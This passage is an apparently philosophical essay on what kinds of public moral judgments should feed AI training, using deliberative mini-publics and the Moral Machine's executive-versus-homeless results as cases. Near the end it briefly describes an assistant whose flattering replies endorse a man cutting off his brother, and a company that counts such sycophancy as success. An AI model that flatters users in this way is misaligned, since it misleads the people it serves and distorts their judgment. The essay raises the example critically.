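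The reply answers the objection that deference would be blind better than it answers the objection to deference itself. A saver willing to take the investment risk can read why the participants changed their minds and still disagree. If she lost an election over pensions, she would at least have had a vote, but she has none in the group. Lafont would therefore let such groups influence decisions but not make them. In passages that *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) reproduces from her book, she suggests that when a group's considered opinion differs from the current majority's, minorities can use it to challenge that majority. Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar conclusion about opinions that AI tools help to collect or summarise. They want people to use these opinions as a compass that suggests directions, not as a fixed marker that prescribes a route.

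The objection applies to every kind of AI training data, since a chatbot's users chose neither the deliberators nor the paid annotators. Unlike a law, a chatbot can be swapped for another, but its users can't inspect the verdicts that shaped it. Fishkin's reply depends on people being able to see the reasons for a verdict, and a reward model keeps only scores. To use his argument, a company would have to publish the deliberators' reasons and give users some way to contest the rules.

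### What the judgments are for

The four-step argument assumes that one kind of judgment is best for every use, but the right data might depend on their purpose. The table compares four purposes, using self-driving cars as the example for the first three.

| Purpose | What to ask | Whom to ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting public reaction | How do you feel about a car that did this? | A representative sample, told what the news would tell them | Approval, strength of feeling, what they would do about it |
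| Describing intuitions | Which group should the car spare? | The population under study | Choice, response time, order, every feature shown, repeat answers |
| Choosing a rule | What may a car take into account, and how should it decide? | Informed people, including those the rule would affect | Answers before and after discussion, reasons, objections, stakes |
| Training an assistant | Which reply is better, and should the assistant learn from your choice? | Users and other people the replies affect | First and revised answers, reasons, doubts, disagreement |

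The Moral Machine's result on social status shows why the purpose matters. In the game, players favoured executives over homeless people, but on the sliders they most often chose equal treatment.

A researcher who wants to describe people's intuitions should keep the clicks, because the preference for executives is part of what they want to describe. The slider responses make it less clear that the clicks measured a real bias, though they don't invalidate the finding. To test this, a researcher could give a random half of the players an "either" button. If the preference disappeared among those players, it was probably only a way of breaking ties.

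Predicting public reaction also calls for quick answers, but to a different question. Awad and colleagues want to anticipate which kinds of fatal crash would offend the public. Most people who read that a car had killed a homeless woman to spare an executive would react without a weekend of discussion, so a forecaster shouldn't have the sample discuss the case first. The clicks would still mislead him, because they suggest that people would approve, while the sliders suggest that many would be angry. He should show people the car's decision and record their response, instead of asking them to decide. He should also ask again a week later, because public anger can grow or fade as people argue about a case.

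The sliders are more useful than the clicks for choosing a rule because players used them to give their views on status directly. They also resemble a small step towards reflective equilibrium. Players judged particular cases, saw an estimate of the preference their choices implied, and many rejected it. But the site didn't let them go back and revise their choices, which would have been the other half of the step. A slider set to the middle also doesn't specify what the car should do instead.

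There is even a case for using the clicks. Philosophers who want to base principles on public opinion disagree about what to take from the public. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Alice Baderin, is to use people's verdicts on particular cases and leave the theorising to philosophers, because the public's verdicts are less likely to come from a theory. Someone following this approach would count the status clicks as evidence against a principle of equal treatment, but would probably then discount them because so many players rejected the preference when they saw it stated. Even an assembly's endorsement wouldn't make a rule of sparing executives acceptable. Its members could be as wrong as Carlyle was, so whoever writes the rule has to examine their arguments as well as count their votes.

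An assistant trained on the clicks could apply the bias outside driving scenarios. If a housing charity used it to sort requests for help, it might rank a company director's message above one from a man sleeping in his car. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people have several layers of preferences, from momentary wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values, and that these can conflict. They want AI systems to support the preferences that people endorse on reflection. A simple first step would be to ask annotators, after each moral choice, whether they would want an assistant to learn from it. A player who had just spared the executive could then say no. The extra question would waste time when annotators are only choosing the more readable of two summaries.

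The answers to that question would need checking too. Kanwal and Tran stress that asking about a preference helps form it, and Haidt warns that making people look for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes. Designers should therefore keep the first answer and ask again some weeks later. A harder problem is that people who talk to an assistant every day may come to endorse whatever its replies have encouraged in them. After a year of flattering replies saying he was right to cut off his brother, a man's considered approval of the model's advice is poor evidence that the advice was good. Some of the reflective answers should therefore come from people who don't use the model.

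Choosing data that suits a company's purpose does not settle which purpose the company should have. If it only wants to predict which replies users will approve of, thumbs-up ratings are suitable data and a sycophantic model is a success. Explaining what is wrong with that aim requires returning to the idea that some judgments deserve more weight than others.

People also reuse data, as AI researchers did with the Moral Machine's clicks. A designer can't foresee every use, but she can store each answer with the exact question, the options and the conditions under which the person gave it.
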